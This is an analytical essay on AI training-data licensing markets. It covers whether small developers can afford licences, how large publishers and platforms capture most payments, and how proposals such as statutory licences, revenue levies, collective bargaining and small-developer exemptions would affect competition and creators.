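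Radsch thinks small developers want such a market. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), she says they often build specialised products from smaller amounts of data, so quality matters more to them. She also says they don't have large teams to negotiate with publishers. One start-up told her about a client looking for magazine layouts. A developer like that could be better off paying a modest price for a clean collection than copying the web for free and sorting through it.

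The law professor Matthew Sag argues that licensing cannot supply enough text to train a general-purpose model. A single work adds almost nothing to a training collection of trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so negotiating is worthwhile only with owners of large collections. Few such owners exist, and they don't have enough text. Sag calculates that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.

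Barnett accepts part of this argument. He told the webinar that licensing is easiest where a few companies own most of the works, as in music, and harder for books and other writing. Where ownership is scattered, he proposes collective licensing modeled on the American music societies ASCAP and BMI, though a start-up would still have to be able to afford the price.

Most competition scholars who have studied existing licensing deals doubt that start-ups can afford them. ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing* summarises Kristelia García's argument that the largest AI companies can pay for high-quality data while smaller start-ups are left out. Christian Peukert, in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025), expects licensing to make entry harder for future challengers, who lack the users and unique data behind the leading models. Radsch agrees that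 new entrants lack the capital and bargaining position to get comparable licences. She also warns that licensing deals could raise rivals' costs and let incumbents pose as responsible buyers after years of copying without permission.

García and Peukert do not conclude that training should be free. García recommends compulsory licences, and Peukert wants a standard system of access.

### The market that Open Markets found

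*Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a 2026 report by Radsch and Karina Montoya for the Open Markets Institute, divides the licensing market into three tiers. A small number of well-known publishers license their work directly to large AI developers, a second group sells through intermediaries, and most publishers and creators receive nothing. The report draws on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups, according to the institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating ‘Content Cannibalization’*.

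Even publishers with direct licences have gained less than they hoped. They used to get noticeably more clicks from AI products than publishers without them. Radsch writes in a Brookings commentary, *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), that this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025, as click-through rates from AI systems fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

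The intermediaries matter most to small developers, because a single account could replace many negotiations. The number of intermediaries has grown from a handful to more than a dozen since 2024. Their charges vary widely. Radsch says TollBit takes nothing from publishers, while ProRata takes half of the revenue. She compares commissions of 30 percent with those Apple and Google charge in their app stores.

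Microsoft now runs its own marketplace, as does Cloudflare, whose network carries about a fifth of web traffic. Radsch expects large technology companies to buy the independent intermediaries or crowd them out. Publishers would then depend for licensing income on some of the companies whose AI products are taking their readers, which she calls a double bind. A small developer might also have to buy its data through a competitor's marketplace. Such a licensing market could entrench Microsoft even if all its prices were low.

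Free copying also weakens the licensing market. The Open Markets Institute reports that the share of AI bots ignoring publishers' access restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months, and several start-ups told Radsch that they would struggle to sell content that developers can still take for free. According to court records described by Copyhype, Meta first tried to license books for training, then gave up after learning that most of the ones it wanted were on LibGen, a pirate site. Start-ups could train on LibGen too, so the episode explains why few licences existed but doesn't show that the lack of them favoured Meta.

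Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) notes that Radsch and Montoya also object to pricing training and grounding separately. Radsch argues that grounding would be useless without a model that had already learned from publishers' work. Combining the two charges could help a new developer if publishers collected part of the training charge with each grounded answer instead of all of it before training began.

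### Bargaining as a group

The publishers and creators in the third tier are scattered and face a few very large buyers, so each has almost no leverage alone. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and online communities form organisations to hold the rights to their information and negotiate with AI developers over payment, permitted uses and reporting.

Their case starts from an old problem in economics, which is that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price toward zero and whoever paid to produce it cannot recover the cost. Producers have been able to recover their costs so far because copyright restricted copying and because extracting what was useful from a large body of text took skilled work. AI now does much of that work cheaply, including for facts and ideas that copyright never covered. That leaves producers to rely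 on secrecy, government money or market power. A company that dominates its industry can profit from information without selling it, so it has reason to fund research that suits its own business and keep the results private.

This is close to Barnett's integration argument, although Barnett trusts private licensing markets and Vincent and colleagues want to restructure them. Vincent and colleagues also take the argument much further. They argue that once everyone can analyse the same public information, the scarce resource is the capital to act on it. Investors then do best by pooling their money and handing control to a few decision-makers, human or AI. At the extreme, this would lead to what they call a "capital singularity", in which a handful of actors, or just one, hold most financial and market power. They do not estimate how likely that is.

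The proposed organisations would hold information that would otherwise be either private or open to everyone, and release it gradually on terms they had negotiated. Vincent and colleagues ask several groups to help:

- Producers would form joint ventures to pool their data and would block developers from training on it without a deal.
- Competition authorities would confirm that such ventures do not break antitrust law, which can treat joint price-setting by competitors as a cartel.
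- Machine-learning researchers would develop better ways to measure how much a piece of data contributes to a model, so that both sides know what they are trading.
- Designers would build tools that let people control how developers use their data.
- AI safety advocates would put money and effort into the campaign, and large technology companies would support it because they need a steady supply of good information.

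Vincent and colleagues consider two alternatives. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have political influence and governments find it hard to coordinate. They also think openly released models might not spread power much if the best models stay closed or making money from open ones takes a lot of capital.

Bargaining together could raise what creators earn. Economists since John Kenneth Galbraith have called this countervailing power, meaning strength on one side of a market that offsets strength on the other. It is less clear whether it would leave more AI developers in business. Suppose three developers each earn $4 billion a year from products that depend on news, and each pays publishers $100 million. The publishers unite and raise the price to $1 billion each. They collect $3 billion a year instead of $300 million, but there are still three developers.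 A fourth developer that expected to earn $500 million a year could have paid the old price but cannot pay the new one. If the publishers asked for a quarter of earnings instead, the three large developers would still pay $1 billion each, while the fourth would pay $125 million and could enter.

The group would have reasons both for and against choosing the second kind of price. It needs several buyers, because a lone buyer could dictate terms. But competition among developers also lowers what they charge users, which reduces the profit the group hopes to share. A group that already gets a good price from three rich companies may not care much about a fourth. Vincent and colleagues expect the representatives to consider their members' welfare and the variety of information as well as money, but that depends on who runs the organisations. Vincent and colleagues also concede in a footnote that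 collective action could create a "labor cartel" that harms markets. Barnett describes a safeguard from older licensing pools, whose members usually kept the right to license separately and whose administrators had no stake in the products that used the rights.

The group's main threat is to withhold its work. If it refused every developer, the smallest could be hurt most. An established developer would miss new reporting, but it has already trained on years of articles and also has its users' data. A start-up would have neither the old articles nor the new ones.

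Vincent and colleagues briefly suggest a way around this, by letting everyone except the market leaders use a shared pool of data under an open licence. Radsch similarly told The Capitol Forum that a payment system must not entrench "big AI", and suggested size thresholds like those in European law, which puts extra duties on very large online platforms. Under either proposal, large developers would pay and small ones would pay less or nothing. Unlike a higher price for everyone, this would reduce the large developers' advantage.

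## The case that large rightsholders take the money

Exempting small developers from paying for training data would not change who receives the money. Most of it could still go to a few publishers and platforms, because dealing with them costs a developer less than dealing with millions of individual writers, and because the developer has more to fear from them if it refuses to pay.

### Why developers buy in bulk

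Negotiating a contract for one essay takes almost as much work as negotiating one for a million. Suppose the lawyers cost $10,000 either way. If a magazine group's archive is worth $20 million to a developer, the legal bill is 0.05% of that. A blogger whose posts are worth $40 would never get an offer. Matthew Sag, a law professor who doubts that licensing can supply enough text, points out that OpenAI could put a price on *Vogue*, *The New Yorker* and *Wired* as a collection, and that dealing with their owner, Condé Nast, is more feasible than dealing with tens of thousands of authors.

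Works also overlap, which is one reason a single work adds almost nothing to a model. Suppose two newspapers cover the same elections, and adding one or both to the training data is worth the same $10 million to a developer. If the papers have different owners, the developer can get them to undercut each other until the price is close to zero. If one company owns both, it can ask for up to $10 million. A large owner can therefore earn more per article than a small one, even when the articles are equally good.

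Even large rightsholders own too little text to train a general-purpose model. By Sag's figure, *The New York Times* would need 316,000 years to match Llama 3's training data, which implies that it produces about 47 million tokens a year, or 130,000 a day. Those tokens would also be too much alike. Sag argues that such an archive may be worth paying for, but that a handful of them would not be enough. Most of the remaining training data comes from works that nobody actively manages or offers for licence. Sag leaves aside narrower models, which may need much less text. For the most capable models, his argument implies that if developers rely on direct licences, the people who wrote most of the training data will get no contract.

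Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, estimates that its whole archive might fetch about $25, according to AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026). Man of Many spent millions of dollars producing more than 10,000 articles over 13 years, but Bright Data, a company that collects web pages in bulk, lists scraped news articles from $250 per 100,000. That price covers a copy of the articles but not permission to train on them, so it would matter less if courts required permission. Until they do, Purcell expects every negotiation to start from Bright Data's price.

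### Dividing a pool

A collecting society could save developers from negotiating with each rightsholder, but it would have to decide how to divide the money. ASCAP, the American music society, has data on which songs people play, but it sends no cheque under $100 and makes no direct deposit under $1, so writers whose songs are rarely played receive nothing. Sag argues that a similar society for AI would lack such data, because nobody can reliably tell which books or articles shaped a model's answer. The best it could do is divide its money equally among everyone with a claim, including anyone whose social media posts were in the training data.

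Suppose developers pay $1 billion into such a pool and the training data contains ten billion documents, so each document earns ten cents. Someone who wrote five forum posts is owed 50 cents, which is below ASCAP's minimum deposit, and so gets nothing. A company that owns ten million documents gets $1 million. If half the documents belong to people below the minimum, and the society shares their money among everyone else, the company gets $2 million.

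Every document earns the same under this rule, so it favours large owners only through the minimum payment. Large publishers would still have good reason to avoid it if they could earn more from their own contracts. News Corp's contract with OpenAI is worth about $50 million a year, fifty times what an owner of ten million documents would get from the pool before any redistribution.

Some researchers think it may be possible to measure what each source contributes. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) propose testing samples of a dataset on small models to predict how much the full dataset would improve a large one. To split the payment within a group of owners, they suggest drawing on Shapley values, from game theory. A member's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the members could join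 the group. In the newspaper example, whichever paper joins first adds $10 million and the other adds nothing, so each gets $5 million.

Jia and colleagues say that making such tests work for millions of datasets and stopping people from gaming the measurements are both unsolved problems. Better measurement would not help most forum users anyway. Dividing $1 billion among ten billion documents gives an average payment of ten cents under any formula, so paying more for one document means paying less for others.

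Sag's tracing problem is less severe for grounding, because the system can record which pages it used. This has made some schemes for smaller publishers possible. The Internet Licensing Collective lets publishers of all sizes license their work for Yahoo's AI search engine and pays them according to how Yahoo uses it (Guaglione, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, 2026). Google is testing payments to publishers whose work "significantly" contributes to its AI answers. That programme has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones, according to Davies and Guaglione's *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (2026).

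How much these publishers earn is unclear. The collective would not disclose Yahoo's fee, and Google's dashboard shows a monthly sum but not how it was calculated. A record of which pages a system fetched also doesn't show what each was worth. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, cites research showing that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves appears in its final answers. Another study he cites found that ChatGPT relies heavily on the discussion site Reddit for background on topics but rarely credits it. A scheme that paid only for cited pages would leave much of that contribution unpaid.

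### Who can make a developer pay

Contract costs explain why small owners get so little, but large owners can also push their price up. In 2024 the lawyer Michael Weinberg argued that big media companies hold a small part of the training data but have enough legal and cultural power to threaten a developer, so they can demand more than their contribution to the model justifies. Radsch notes in her Brookings commentary that the well-known publishers with direct deals are also the ones most likely to be able to sue.

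Individual authors can also win money if they sue as a group and the law sets a minimum payment for each work. Anthropic's settlement pays about $3,000 per book, regardless of how well known the author is. But in the US, that minimum applies only to works registered in time with the Copyright Office, and few people register their forum posts.

A company that can block access to content may not need the copyright to charge for it. Reddit does not own its users' posts, so, according to Sag, it could never sue a developer for infringing them. It could still sell Google and OpenAI reliable access to them. Jia and colleagues report that Reddit made $203 million from data licences up to early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

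Publishers also use blocking to bargain. Tens of thousands of bots try to copy pages from the magazine group People Inc. every day, and Pachal reports that the company blocks all but 38 of them. A small site can block bots too, but a developer is less likely to miss its pages. Blocking can also reduce a publisher's traffic. In an analysis Purcell cites, publishers that blocked every AI crawler lost around 23% of their visits, while scrapers that ignored the block kept copying.

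Many smaller rightsholders hope that the large deals will set a going rate for everyone. Weinberg thinks the deals are more likely to use up the available money. A big media company wants the largest share it can get, and any money paid to others leaves less for it. The terms are secret, so an independent artist cannot cite them as a benchmark. Weinberg expects an outcome like Spotify's, where he says record labels and a few stars do well while most musicians earn very little.

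This argument holds only if developers have a fairly fixed budget for licences. If courts treated the deals as proof of a market and ruled that training required permission, developers would have to spend more, and small owners would have a claim they may lack today. Weinberg recognises that the deals make such a ruling slightly more likely, but he opposes it because he thinks training is fair use and paying everyone would be a bad idea.

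Large publishers have also begun to work together on terms. *The New York Times* has joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licensing (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Common standards could make negotiations easier for smaller publishers, but they don't oblige developers to buy from those publishers.

Purcell agrees with Weinberg that the biggest deals are a poor guide for everyone else. He calls News Corp's contract with OpenAI good business but complains that boards are treating "an outlier as the market rate". News Corp receives part of the reported $250 million as credits for OpenAI's technology rather than cash. Purcell cites a count that the leading AI companies have committed roughly $3 billion to some 50 publisher deals since 2023, an average of about $60 million each. News Corp's deal is about four times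 that, which is a large difference but not an enormous one. Most publishers have no deal at all. Purcell thinks a mid-sized independent could expect low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year at best, and says the AI companies aren't calling.

### Is unequal payment a problem?

Some inequality may reflect what developers need. A live feed of financial news is worth more to them than a thousand rewritten press releases. Purcell himself thinks original photography, first-hand product tests and local reporting can still command a price, because a scraper cannot find them anywhere else. On this view, a publisher's success should depend on how distinctive its work is rather than on its size.

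Radsch finds that local newspapers, indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English are effectively absent from the market for AI training data, though a local paper may be the only source on its town council. Perhaps few people ask chatbots about that council, and the paper's absence reflects low demand. But it could also reflect the cost of making a deal or the paper's inability to sue. These explanations are hard to tell apart because most contracts are confidential.

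Authors could also benefit without receiving a royalty. Licensing income can keep a newspaper open and its reporters paid. In *The fight that Hollywood and newsrooms have in common*, Pearce (2026) argues that media workers now suffer less from their employers' power than from its limits against far larger technology companies. If he is right, a reporter could gain from a better deal for the employer. How much the reporter gains depends on whether the employer spends the money on journalism or keeps it as profit.

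### What publishers pass on to authors

Very little of the licensing money visibly reaches the people who created the work. Jia and colleagues examined 73 publicly known data deals and found only six that mentioned sharing revenue with contributors. Only one of those six had a publicly known amount, HarperCollins's $2,500 per book. The deals that disclosed a price but mentioned no revenue sharing totaled $677.3 million. Publishers may share more than this suggests, since 57 of the 73 deals disclosed no amount and the list leans towards large American and English-language deals.

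Book authors have more control if they kept their rights. HarperCollins let its authors choose whether to take part, and some refused. Fortune (2024) quotes the writer Daniel Kibblesmith saying he would "probably do it for a billion dollars". The Authors Guild's *AI Licensing for Authors* argues that ordinary publishing contracts don't include AI training rights and that an author should usually receive 75 to 85 percent of the fee. Some academic presses offer 25 percent. Academics are in a weaker position because they often sign over their entire copyright.

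The academic publisher Wiley has defended licensing without asking authors to opt in. A spokesman quoted by The New Publishing Standard said that case-by-case choices would support developers' "specious claim that licensing is not scalable". Licensing without opt-in partly answers Sag's objection, because a publisher that doesn't have to consult each author can license thousands of books at once. But it also prevents authors from holding out for a better share.

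Whether journalists receive a share of the money depends largely on the country. French law entitles newsroom staff to an "appropriate and equitable" part of what publishers earn from neighbouring rights, which are separate from copyright and cover online use of their articles. *Le Monde*'s contract with OpenAI includes such money, according to the French law firm DDG. Briefly's *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists* reports that *Le Monde* has committed 25% of its AI licensing revenue to its journalists with no upper limit, while other agreements provide fixed sums of several hundred euros a year. Most newsroom unions in the United States have never seen their employers' AI contracts. The union at *The New York Times* has been bargaining for a share, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

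Journalists at the news agency Reuters have asked for a share too. Reuters' revenue rose by about $25 million (12%) to $232 million in a recent quarter, largely because of AI licensing, according to *Reuters Sells Its Stories to AI Companies* (Shah, 2026). The journalists' union says management refused to give its members any of this income (The NewsGuild, 2026, *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike*). The two sides reached a tentative contract on 7 December. It includes new AI guardrails and raises wages by 12% over three years, according to *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift* (Lindsay, 2026). The union had put inflation at nearly 4% a year, and at that rate the raise would do little more than keep up with prices.

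## The case that the terms decide

How much of the licensing money reaches journalists depends on national law and their contracts. Several scholars and the head of one AI company similarly think that payment can protect large companies or leave room for small ones, depending on who has to pay, when and how much, and whether rightsholders can refuse.

Four proposals set very different terms. Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, wants a single statutory licence that gives every developer the same access. García would tolerate exclusive deals for a limited time and then open the material to everyone. In *Win-Win*, the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben (2025) proposes letting developers train freely and charging them for the finished service. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, called for a levy on AI revenue in his March 2026 *Financial Times* article, *AI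 companies should pay a content levy in Europe*.

| Proposal | When a developer pays | How much | Can the rightsholder refuse? | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peukert | When it trains on copyrighted web material | A regulated fee | No | Rightsholders, through collecting societies |
| García | When it uses material that a competitor has had exclusively for about six months | A statutory rate, somewhat worse than a good private deal | Not once the licence has started | The rightsholder |
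| Senftleben | When it puts an AI service on the market | A levy on the service | Training needs no licence | Authors, through collecting societies |
| Mensch | When it earns revenue from AI models in Europe | 1 to 1.5% of revenue | Not for training on material that is openly online | A European fund for new work and culture |

### Equal access

Under Peukert's licence, a developer would pay one fee and could then train on any copyrighted web material. A public body would review the fee periodically, much as a panel of judges does for some American music royalties. Peukert expects larger developers to pay more of the total, because they want more data and gain more from a better model, but whether they would depends on how the fee is calculated. A start-up building a general-purpose model needs much of the same text as Google, so a fee per page could cost the two companies about the same,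 while a fee based on revenue would cost Google more.

Peukert compared this licence with the alternatives in *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study commissioned by the European Parliament. He estimates that a statutory licence with a modest royalty would produce about $14 billion more in welfare each year than the next best policy, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Report Endorses Compulsory Copyright Licensing for AI Training* (2025). In his analysis, voluntary licensing adds the cost of clearing rights and leaves gaps in the data. Free use gives people less reason to create new work. Free use with an opt-out does worst, because it loses data and raises no money.

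The $14 billion figure estimates welfare and does not directly measure how many developers would stay in business. PYMNTS points out that too high a fee could itself keep new companies out. Peukert expects users of AI to bear most of the royalty, but a start-up can pass the cost on only if it already has customers. He discloses that he belongs to VG WORT and GEMA, two German collecting societies.

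García's licence would apply only after a publisher makes an exclusive deal. About six months later, any other developer could use the material at the statutory rate. She borrows the idea of a penalty default, a legal rule that lawmakers make unattractive so that people negotiate something better. A publisher that dislikes the statutory rate could avoid it by never selling exclusively.

A six-month delay would do little harm to a start-up that wants an archive of old magazines, but it would make news nearly worthless. In a large field experiment, Peukert and his colleagues found that personalised news recommendations lost all their effect on clicks within a day and a half without fresh data on what the reader had clicked. The experiment tested click data rather than articles, but news articles also lose value quickly.

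García's statutory licence would probably not have saved ROSS, the legal search start-up. She describes the licence as a fallback for when bargaining fails, but she also says that only exclusive dealing triggers it. Thomson Reuters granted no exclusive licence to the Westlaw headnotes, which it kept for its own products. A publisher could also avoid the statutory rate by offering a licence to anyone for $50 million, even if only three developers could afford it.

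### Charging for the finished product

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, Senftleben warns that requiring payment before training imposes costs at the wrong stage and may prevent the innovation that the scheme is supposed to permit. Under a levy on finished services, a start-up pays only once it has something to sell, so it owes nothing if its model fails.

Mensch's levy follows the same timing and would cover foreign developers when they sell in Europe. Mistral's external affairs chief told AFP that the company had a rate of 1 to 1.5 percent in mind. In return, developers would get protection from liability for training on material accessible online. Mensch says the European opt-out has proved unworkable because copyrighted works keep spreading online and the legal protections are patchy. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for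 Its Content* reports that Mistral offers the levy as a way to start a discussion, not as a finished policy.

Mistral would benefit from this bargain. It would have to pay the levy, but so would American and Chinese competitors, which Mensch says train at home under permissive copyright rules or none. Mistral would also benefit from the legal protection. A month before his article, the French news site Mediapart reported that Mistral had trained on *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. Mistral told AFP that it respects opt-outs, but that popular works appear online so often that it is hard to exclude them completely.

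A revenue-based levy takes little from a company that earns little from AI, but such a company can be large. Google can add AI to its search engine and email without charging separately for it, and Meta has given models away. A levy on AI sales alone would miss much of what these companies gain, while a start-up that sells only access to its model would pay on all its revenue. A levy on all of Google's revenue would overcharge it, since Google earned most of its money from search advertising long before it had a chatbot. A revenue-based levy could therefore favour the largest developers unless it has a good rule for attributing revenue to AI.

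Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) reports that Mensch also wants direct licences for uses beyond training to continue and expand. A large publisher could therefore still sell its live news to a large developer for grounding, on terms that a small developer could not match.

His fund would avoid having to divide royalties among billions of documents, because it would finance new work instead of paying for old work. A blogger whose posts had helped train a model would get nothing unless the fund chose to support the blogger's new work. Matthew Sag has objected that collective payment for training amounts to a tax. At an April 2026 panel, he said he would welcome taxing language models to pay for worthy causes, but that lawmakers should then call it a tax (Tushnet 2026, *Unanticipated Consequences of New Technologies and Practices*). Mensch's levy arguably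 comes close to this already.

The law professor Daniel Gervais warned the same panel against levies, citing American experience. Congress had put a royalty on digital audio recorders and blank media in a law that seemed well designed, but the technology soon disappeared from the market. A levy on revenue is less likely to become obsolete than a levy on a particular device, though lawmakers would still have to define an AI service.

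### What governments have proposed

India's government has come closest to Peukert's licence. In December 2025, a committee of its industry department proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to. Rightsholders would not be able to refuse. A government-appointed committee would set royalties as a share of revenue, and developers would pay only once they commercialised their systems. One central body would collect the money and pass it on through collecting societies.

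The committee published this as a working paper for consultation, and it has no legal force unless India changes its Copyright Act. Indian courts have also been considering whether developers need a licence. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) lists the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI among recent outcomes and summarises it as "Training is fair dealing" (fair dealing is the Indian counterpart of fair use). If that position holds, a mandatory royalty would make developers pay for training they could otherwise do for free. Because the royalty would be based on revenue, a start-up would at least not have to pay before it had customers.

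Brazil's AI bill would require developers to pay for protected works, and it lists the developer's size among the factors for calculating the payment. The benefit to a small developer would depend on later rules and negotiations, because the bill does not set a fixed discount or exempt everyone below a certain size. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

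The European Parliament did not follow Peukert's recommendation. Its resolution of 10 March 2026 called for voluntary collective licences in each sector, with help from the EU's intellectual property office, which would also manage opt-outs. The Parliament wanted developers to fully disclose what they train on. If a developer did not, courts would presume that it had infringed copyright unless the developer proved otherwise. The resolution urges the European Commission to act but does not change the law. The Commission planned to begin its review of the 2019 copyright directive no earlier than June 2026.

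The presumption could matter more to a start-up than the licences. Keeping full records of training data costs money even when every work in it is lawful, and a large developer can spread that cost over far more customers. But records could help a start-up prove that it had not used a publisher's work, which might spare it a lawsuit.

In March 2026 the White House suggested that Congress consider collective rights systems, which would let rightsholders negotiate together without breaking antitrust law. The proposal would not have obliged anyone to buy a licence, and it left the courts to decide whether developers need one. Six months later the Justice Department urged the Manhattan court to rule that training is fair use. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (Shimel, 2026) describes this as Washington adopting the AI industry's argument. If the court rules that way, publishers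 could not charge for training alone, even as a group.

### A model of collective bargaining

*Market Design for AI* (2026), by the economists and legal scholars Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to compare free use with strong copyright. Its main result is that neither gives people enough reason to create high-quality work. Creators earn nothing under free use, and they earn too little under strong individual rights because a developer with few competitors can hold down the price. An intermediary that bargains for all the creators can correct this if everyone has full information.

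In a simplified example, a developer values each of a reporter's investigations at $10,000. The first costs the reporter $1,000, the second $2,000, and so on. If the developer offers one price for all of them, its best offer is $5,000. The reporter then produces five and makes $10,000 after costs, while the developer makes $25,000. Four more investigations would have been worth more than they cost, but to get them the developer would have to pay more for the first five too.

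An intermediary could instead charge $10,000 per investigation, with a fixed discount of $30,000 off the total, and pass the money on in the same way. The reporter now has reason to produce nine. The developer pays $60,000 and makes $30,000, while the reporter makes $15,000, so both are better off. Dai and colleagues prove that a scheme with a fixed part and a part that rises with the creator's effort can restore the efficient amount of work in their model.

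They also find that a developer pushes the price of unusual work furthest below its value to society, because the developer wants data that represent what people commonly write. They call this the originality penalty. As AI improves, creators rely on it more, their work becomes more alike, and the models trained on that work get worse. The intermediary counters the originality penalty by dividing the money according to each creator's contribution to total welfare.

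Dai and colleagues do not offer this as a finished policy, because they assume that the intermediary knows everyone's effort and contribution and acts faithfully for its members. Their model also covers bargaining with only one AI firm, so it supports collective bargaining as a way to pay creators better but cannot show whether a second developer could afford to enter.

A scheme that pays creators more can still leave some of them selling none of their own work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock photography site, that sells both people's pictures and AI pictures trained on them. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to keep the weaker photographer's sales high enough that she stays, because she would take her data with her if she left. If it shares AI revenue with her, that income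 keeps her there, and the platform can raise the price of human-made pictures to a level at which she sells none.

The photographer earns more than before, but she ends up depending on the platform that displaced her. Total welfare rises, but consumers are worse off. These results hold even though the AI is no better and no cheaper than it was without payment. They depend on photographers being able to withdraw their data by leaving, which most people who have written on the open web cannot do.

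### Whether collective licensing can work

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, presented collective licensing as a possible compromise in a November 2025 talk, *Generative AI*. She examined it more closely in a 2026 paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, including versions with statutory payments and levies on commercial AI products. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) summarises her paper, in which she warns of prohibitive transaction costs and of economic, practical and moral problems that any scheme would have to solve. Large publishers may negotiate their own licences, but the costs for individual authors are so high that collective licensing is infeasible without intervention.

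Publishers dispute that licensing is impractical. Stratton (2025), who used to work for the American publishers' association, argues in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* that developers can license professional works and can afford to. Stratton and Samuelson could both be right, because developers can sign contracts with a few hundred publishers for the books and journals they control, but not with everyone who wrote the billions of pages on the web. A law that required payment only for professionally published works would be easier to run, but it would send the money to the companies that already have licensing deals.

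Voluntary societies cover only the people who join. Sweden's music society STIM announced an AI licence in September 2025, and British and American societies have started similar schemes. But such licences were still "rare in the EU", according to a 2025 EU Council questionnaire quoted by Wolters Kluwer. Small creators may not know about the schemes or have time to join them, so a developer that buys a licence can still face claims from anyone who hasn't joined.

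Nordic countries have dealt with gaps like this through extended collective licensing, which lets a collecting society also license the works of non-members unless they opt out. For AI training in Europe, this would conflict with the existing exception for text and data mining. Wolters Kluwer explains that only owners who had already opted out of that exception would have rights to license, and those who still objected would have to opt out of the collective license too.

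A legal duty to pay may make a voluntary market grow. Gervais, who defends voluntary collective licensing with Erin Finlay in *Collective Management* (2026), told the April panel that the American Copyright Clearance Center had only modest success until 1994. That year an appeals court ruled that the oil company Texaco's systematic copying of journal articles was not fair use, which gave companies a reason to buy the Center's licences. The Center published Gervais and Finlay's paper and sells an AI licence, so it has a stake in the argument, but the Texaco example is a good one. Low demand for AI licences today does not prove that developers would find them unworkable if the law required them.

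Some publishers have built a voluntary system without waiting for such a ruling. *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, by the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, describes Really Simple Licensing, a technical standard that websites can use to state their terms to AI companies. A collective organisation negotiates and collects royalties for its members, so developers have a single point of contact. Public Knowledge wants payment to reach independent journalists without becoming another barrier to entry.

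### The right to refuse

Statutory licences take away the right to refuse, which many authors value more than a small royalty. A novelist may be unwilling at any price to help build a machine that imitates her. Rebecca Tushnet told the April panel that payment can also miss the point for people who write fan fiction. She compared it to having someone over for dinner and then being offered money for the meal.

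A statutory licence could also conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Member countries may allow copying without permission only in "certain special cases", and only if it does not interfere with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner's legitimate interests. A licence to copy nearly everything online is hard to describe as a special case, although exceptions for private copying also cover huge numbers of works and have survived. Training probably reduces the normal sales of any one work only slightly. Wolters Kluwer is mainly concerned that authors would lose the power to prevent uses they object to, which might be disproportionate however much they were paid.

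A narrow licence is easier to defend but less useful to a developer. If it covers only copying during training, a publisher could still sue when a model reproduces a memorised passage. A Munich court has held that reproducing song lyrics in this way can infringe copyright. If the licence also covers those outputs, it allows AI products to compete with the works themselves, which makes a conflict with the treaty more likely.

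Peukert replies that the alternative to a common licence is a patchwork of exclusive deals, which he thinks poses a far greater risk to competition. Lawmakers face a choice between authors' control and developers' access, because the right that lets the novelist refuse a licence also let Thomson Reuters refuse ROSS. They could partly separate the two cases by letting individual authors opt out while barring companies from refusing only their competitors. Another option is mandatory collective management, in which a collecting society, rather than each owner, decides whether to grant a licence. But the society could then threaten to refuse everyone, so it would need a duty to offer fair terms.

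### Who sets the rate

Once rightsholders cannot refuse, someone has to set the price. Peukert wants the rate-setting body to use evidence about how different types of data improve models. The largest developers hold most of that evidence and can hire economists to present it. Large publishers and record companies can hire economists too. A start-up with twenty employees probably won't take part in the proceedings, though the rate will still apply to it.

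The two sides at the hearing might also settle on a high price. Publishers would earn more from it, and a large developer may accept it if the fee keeps competitors out. Established streaming services conceded a second royalty in a 2008 rate proceeding, which shows how this could happen.

Lawmakers could pay for someone to represent small developers, require large developers to share their evidence, or set a maximum rate. They could also set a separate rate for small companies, as the US has at times done for small webcasters. None of this guarantees a good price. Music rightsholders already complain that statutory licences deny them the full market value of their work, and they would make the same complaint at an AI rate hearing.

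### Exemptions for small developers

Governments could also let small developers pay less or nothing. In *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era*, Malone and Pasquale propose a "learnright", a new right over the use of works for AI learning. Large developers would pay more under it, and start-ups proportionally less. Hunter Walk's safe harbour has a similar purpose, though it requires transparency instead of payment.

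A badly designed exemption discourages growth. Suppose a 1.5% levy exempts companies with revenue of up to €20 million and charges larger ones on all their revenue. A company that grows from €19.9 million to €20.1 million gains €200,000 in revenue and owes €301,500. To stay exempt, it might turn customers away or split in two. Charging only on revenue above €20 million, as income tax bands do with income, avoids this, and the same company would then owe €1,500.

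Choosing what to measure is harder. A new developer can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it earns anything, so an exemption based on revenue would cover some well-funded companies. A limit on training costs would exclude them, but it might also exclude a university that uses a government supercomputer. A large developer could also benefit from the exemption by financing a small developer and using its model, unless the law counted the two as one company.

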